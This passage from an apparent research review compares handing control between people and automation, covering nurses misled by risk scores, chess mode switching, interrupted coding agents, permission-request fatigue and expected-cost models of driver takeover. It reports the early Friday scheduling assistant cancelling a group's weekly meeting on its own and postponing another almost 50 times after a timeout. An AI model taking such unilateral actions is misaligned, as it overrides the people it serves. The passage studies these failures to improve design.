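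Participants told emergencies from other cases 53 to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose that without AI they rate emergencies 3 points higher than other patients, on average. A 67% improvement widens the gap to 5 points. A 100% loss removes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that other patients get ratings 0.6 points higher than emergencies.

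The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy alone, so the nurses should have been able to correct it, but they did not. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference. The researchers' further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, rather than that they were lazy or deliberately left the decision to it.

Drivers in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues coped much better with faulty automation, but they could see the obstacles it had missed. A nurse given a wrong risk score has no such obvious sign of the error. The evidence from driving that people can overrule faulty guidance may therefore not apply to advice they cannot check at a glance. However, nearly all the participants in the nursing study were students, and they were reading records rather than working at a bedside, where they might have noticed other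 signs.

### Choosing between guidance and delegation

People often change their level of help when they can choose it at each step. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied eight club chess players who shared each move with a chess program. Before every turn, the player chose whether to name a type of piece for the program to move or to move a type of piece that the program named.

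The players changed roles in 133 of the 381 turns analysed (35%). Their gaze was spread more widely over the board before a switch than before other turns, which fits the idea that they switched when a position was hard to judge. The players had said beforehand which role they would prefer with partners of different strengths, but only three of the eight followed those preferences. A one-off question in a settings menu may therefore be a poor guide to how much help a person will want later.

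The researchers also trained a model to predict switches from signals such as gaze and the difficulty of the position. It scored 0.65 on the F1 scale, which combines the share of switches detected with the share of predictions that were right. Predicting a switch on every turn would score about 0.52 if the measure refers to switches alone. An assistant that changed roles by itself on such weak evidence would often annoy its user, but it could reasonably offer the change, because declining takes a chess player very little effort.

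Switching is also easier in chess than in most work. The game stops between turns, the whole position is visible, and both partners are playing to win. Programmers who interrupt an agent have to work out what it has done so far, which may be one reason they interrupt in far fewer turns.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

An agent sorting a spreadsheet can usually wait until tomorrow, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver decides what to do. A person need not take over the task as soon as an agent is suspended, so the research on takeover time has little bearing on most office work. Pausing an agent is more like a minimal risk manoeuvre, without the danger of stopping in a lane of traffic. However, some agents may do harm by stopping, such as one defending a network against an attack.

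Stopping an agent cleanly also takes some engineering, because the old run may have output waiting to be published. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a system that first withdraws the old run's permission to publish, then gives the new run any finished computation that is still valid, so it doesn't have to start over. When they replayed the timing of real interruptions to coding agents, the system published no outdated output. Drivers have no equivalent because they can't save the state of the traffic and return to it.

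Undoing a step is another advantage, but not every step allows it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the Anthropic study, reports that about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. That sounds reassuring until one counts the actions in a long task. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 would include at least one with probability

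$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

An agent that sends emails or payments will take many such actions, while one that reads documents may take none. A message that the goal has changed can reach the first agent too late, as can happen in a car.

Even a reversible action is hard to undo if nobody knows whether it happened. Zhu and colleagues tested agents on twelve tasks in which the first attempt at an important step, such as a booking, returned an unclear reply. The agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the step had gone through, about as many as the 70 they completed with clear replies, but only 14 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached an unclear reply, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried the step. A person who takes over at that point could easily pay a refund twice, or wrongly assume that someone has already paid it.

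An agent can ask for approval before each risky step, which works like a takeover request with no deadline, but people pay less attention to these requests when they are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. A high rate is to be expected because most requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that passing a decision to a person does not help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They give the example of a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment by itself but should ask before cancelling an important meeting.

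Regaining context can be harder in software than in driving, where a person who looks up can see most of what matters. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers interrupted while fixing a bug needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover, and those interrupted while working on security or a program's overall design needed 30 to 60 minutes. Those programmers were returning to their own work, whereas someone taking over from an agent has to understand changes that they did not make and may never have seen.

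The median turn in the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected lasted about 20 seconds, so a person taking over would have little to catch up on. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, long enough for an agent to change dozens of files. Taking over such a run is easier if the agent keeps a current record of what it has finished, what it has promised to other people and which steps it could not confirm. Mirsky and colleagues recommend storing responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the state of the task. The agent has to write this record before the interruption, because once its instructions change it may describe its earlier work in terms of the wrong goal.

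## Comparing the three options in a calculation

Suspending assistance goes wrong when the person takes over too late or too clumsily. Keeping it goes wrong when the automation pursues a goal the person has dropped. A designer can weigh these failures by multiplying the probability of each by its cost. Let *m* be the probability of a late takeover and *q* the probability that assistance left on pursues the wrong goal. Suspension then has the lower expected cost when

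$$q\,C_{\text{wrong}} > m\,C_{\text{late}}$$

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a comparison of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit from right ones, and how often failures occur. Suppose a person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of other cases, while a machine misses 1% and raises a false alarm in 5%. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the person is the better choice when one case in 1,000 is a failure, but the machine is better when one in 100 is.

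Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this analysis considered how accurate each response was but not how fast. They describe a related model by Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer, in which the automation takes control when the person cannot respond effectively in time. Inagaki also modelled engine failures during an aircraft's takeoff run, when the pilot must quickly choose between continuing and braking. A wrong decision to brake can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. Inagaki concluded that whether the pilot or the automation should make this decision depends on the situation.

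### Asking, waiting and taking control back

An assistant can also ask the person and reconsider if no answer comes. Researchers working on adjustable autonomy, in which software varies how much it decides for itself, have studied this approach most directly. In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California began using software assistants called Fridays, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. A Friday often had to judge whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew this better than the Friday did, but might not reply.

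*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Friday's early failures. The first version of Friday asked the user and waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One copy of Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

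Their solution was to plan a sequence of steps, such as asking, waiting, buying time and taking control back. For an assistant that asks and then decides for itself at time *T*, the expected value is

$$\int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + P(\text{no answer by } T)\,[Q_A - W(T)]$$

*Q*<sub>H</sub> is the expected quality of the person's decision and *Q*<sub>A</sub> is that of the assistant's, both allowing for the harm from mistakes. The function *p*(*t*) describes when an answer is likely to arrive, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until time *t*.

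Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives a simple rule for when to stop waiting. If *h* is the chance per minute that somebody who has not yet answered will do so, waiting another minute is worthwhile while

$$h\,(Q_H - Q_A) > W'(t)$$

Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. If the user's decision is worth 10 points more than Friday's, waiting for someone at a desk makes sense as long as each minute of delay subtracts less than 2 points. For someone on a handheld device, the threshold is 0.17 points per minute. A fixed five-minute limit doesn't account for this difference or for how much harm a bad decision would do.

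Friday could postpone the meeting to give the user more time to answer, at some inconvenience to everyone else. Scerri and colleagues found this most useful when the user was moderately likely to answer. A user who rarely answers will probably not use the extra time, and one who answers quickly does not need it. The table gives the expected values they calculated for three situations.

| Situation | Friday decides alone | Asks, then decides | Asks, postpones, then decides |
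|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away and only a passive participant | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

No strategy was best in every situation, but asking and then waiting indefinitely scored far below zero in all of them, partly because the model's penalty for waiting rose exponentially. Friday asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. When it was small, a mistake did little harm, and when it was very large, Friday could be confident that it should leave the meeting alone.

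Ten people used the system heavily for about seven months, during which it monitored nearly 700 meetings and did not repeat the earlier serious mistakes. This is encouraging, though there was no comparison group and the earlier version was easy to improve on. The model also treats each decision separately, but people are less likely to answer any request promptly when several arrive at once, as Waymo's remote helpers found during the San Francisco power cut. Scerri and colleagues left partial transfers of control to future work, so their model compares handing over with carrying on but does not cover a gradual handover.

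*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) applies similar planning to cars. Its model tracks the time remaining, the last message to the driver and an estimate of the driver's state from imperfect sensors. It then either sends another, more insistent message or abandons the transfer and has the car pull over. The model assumes that the car can always pull over safely, which excludes the hardest cases.

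Mirsky and colleagues suggest using transfer-of-control strategies to decide when today's AI agents should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. The models would have to account for uncertain results from software tools, irreversible actions, and limits on what the agent may do. Measuring the harm of waiting in seconds would be a poor guide for an agent whose next action might be a payment that can't be reversed.

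### Withholding help so that the person keeps listening

The calculations so far count only the present decision, but help given now can change how people respond to help later. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models an AI that advises someone who may stop paying attention to it. The person follows the advice with a probability called engagement. Engagement falls when the advice is unnecessary and rises when the advice prevents a mistake or when the person ignores it and gets the decision wrong.

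In the main simulation, each unnecessary piece of advice multiplies engagement by 0.7. After five of them, a person who began by following all advice follows it only 17% of the time. Suppose this person then faces an unfamiliar problem that they would solve 30% of the time alone. Advice raises their chance of success to only 42%, whereas someone who still followed all advice would be certain to succeed.

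Familiar and unfamiliar problems alternated every 20 decisions. The simulated person decided correctly 91% of the time when the AI planned when to help, 85% when it always gave advice, and 77% when it never did. The planning AI gave no advice on familiar problems, which the person always solved without help. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered success on familiar problems to 80%, the best policy was to help every time. Withholding help therefore improved results only when the person was very likely to succeed without it.

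Steyvers and Mayer had not tested the model on people. It assumes that the AI is never wrong and that people can tell how they would have done without it. In the model, "engagement" means heeding the AI, which is different from following the task. The simulated person's ability never changes, so the model leaves out the practice people get from working unaided. Including practice would strengthen the case for sometimes withholding help, and allowing for bad advice would make heeding the AI less valuable.

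### An illustrative example

Consider again the car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle. The following numbers are illustrative. Takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, roughly in line with laboratory averages. With a time budget of *B* seconds, the probability that the driver makes no input in time is

$$m = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(B/2.5)}{0.5}\right)$$

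where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 2% for a seven-second budget and 8% for five seconds. If a late takeover and a wrong goal cost the same, suspending assistance wins only when the assistance is more likely than that to pursue the wrong goal.

It is often unrealistic to assume that a late takeover and a wrong goal are equally harmful. If a late takeover leads to a crash and a wrong goal leads to a missed exit, the crash may be thousands of times worse. Once a late takeover is more than about 51 times as harmful as a wrong goal, suspension cannot be the best option with a seven-second budget, even if the assistance is certain to have the wrong goal. With a five-second budget, the threshold is about 12 times.

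In the table, the costs are equal again, and one other assumption changes at a time. Each figure is the probability of a wrong goal above which suspending assistance is the best option.

| Change to the example | 7-second budget | 5-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Slower driver, with a median of 4 s | 13% | 33% |
| First input must come 4 s before the obstacle | 36% | 97% |
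| 5% of timely takeovers begin with a dangerous manoeuvre | 6.9% | 13% |
| Car brakes at 1 m/s² from the moment of the request | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Car stops itself if the driver has not acted, at a tenth of the cost of a late takeover | 1.5% | 5.9% |

With a seven-second budget, raising the median takeover time by 60% makes a late takeover more than six times as likely. If 5% of drivers steer badly however long they have, a longer budget cannot bring the risk below 5%, so the designer has to improve the manoeuvre itself. Gentle braking extends the budget from seven seconds to 8.2 and more than halves the chance of a late takeover.

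The safe stop helps less than one might expect, because the car must start braking well before the time budget runs out. Stopping at 5 m/s² takes 77 m, so with a seven-second budget the car can wait only 4.2 seconds for the driver. By then 15% of drivers have not acted, and most of them would have done so before the deadline. If a stop were rated a fifth as bad as a late takeover instead of a tenth, the safe stop would do more harm than good.

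But the basic example counts an input after 6.9 seconds as in time, which is too generous when the obstacle is 3 m away. Under the stricter four-second rule in the table, 36% of drivers would be too late with a seven-second budget. Stopping the car for all of them would reduce the expected loss from 36% to 3.6% of the loss from a late takeover. The value of a safe stop depends heavily on how much time a driver needs after the first input.

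Partial assistance needs two more numbers. Let *r* be the fraction of the cost of late takeovers that it prevents, and *f* the fraction of the cost of a wrong goal that remains. With equal costs, its expected cost is

$$(1-r)\,m + f\,q$$

If *r* and *f* are both one half, the result of partial assistance is midway between those of suspending and keeping assistance, so it can never be the best option. It can be the best only when *r* is greater than *f*. With *r* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, it is best when the probability of a wrong goal is between 0.8% and 4.6% for a seven-second budget, or between 3.5% and 19% for a five-second budget.

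In the experiment with fallen boxes, guidance along the right path prevented 59% of collisions, which is some evidence on *r*. Nobody seems to have measured *f* for distracted drivers in an emergency, and it could exceed 1 if the driver's steering and the automation's steering cancel out. The adaptive rule that Shehmar and colleagues proposed may raise *r*, but it may also raise *f* because it assesses drivers against the automation's own path.

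### When nobody knows the probabilities

A car has no ready value for *q* when its driver tugs the wheel, because changes of goal are rare and hard to detect. It also has little information about how quickly the driver will respond. Inagaki (2003) argues in *Adaptive Automation* that only quantitative work can settle who should have authority, but also quotes Thomas Sheridan's remark that the data needed to compare people with machines in a given context are mostly unavailable.

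Designers can reply that they only need to know which side of the threshold a situation falls on, which they can work out in advance. If a lorry sheds its load and the driver has not touched the controls, a wrong goal is very unlikely. If the driver has indicated and is steering firmly towards an exit, the old route is almost certainly wrong. A rule for each of these cases would still be correct even if the estimates had large errors.

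A fixed rule can work well when conditions are stable. For choosing speakers, Scerri and colleagues replaced their planning software with three lines of code. The code waited for the group's leader to decide and eventually made the choice itself. In three past cases, it would have closed the bidding within hours of the planner. Users could also set limits, such as forbidding the assistant, Friday, to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

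Some rules need hardly any estimate of the person's goal. Inagaki suggests that the aircraft in the Cali crash should have retracted its speedbrakes automatically when the pilots applied full thrust, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting full thrust with the speedbrakes extended.

A rule can also use new evidence. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021) use repeated sensor readings to forecast road conditions and the driver's state, and to decide when to issue an early warning or request a takeover. This gives the car better estimates than a fixed average would, if its sensors detect what matters.

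The method still has problems when the rules are set in advance. The probabilities can depend on the option chosen. Drivers respond faster when they have less time, so using one distribution of response times for both time budgets probably exaggerates the difference between them. People also adapt to the rules. Some of Friday's users began arriving early so that Friday would not postpone their meetings, and drivers who learn that the car will always stop may respond less promptly.

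Failures by the automation and the driver may also be linked. A confusing scene can both mislead the automation and slow the driver, so average values of *m* and *q* are least reliable when the choice is hardest. Rare cases can also make the estimates unreliable. In the example, a 15-second budget leaves only about one driver in 6,000 too late, but if one in 1,000 has fallen asleep, the true figure is about seven times higher.

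Finally, an average can hide who is harmed. Keeping assistance on might save many drivers a little trouble but occasionally injure a pedestrian, and the expected value would depend on how much weight the designer gave the injury. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A designer could first set a maximum acceptable risk of injury, then compare delay and inconvenience only among the options that meet it.
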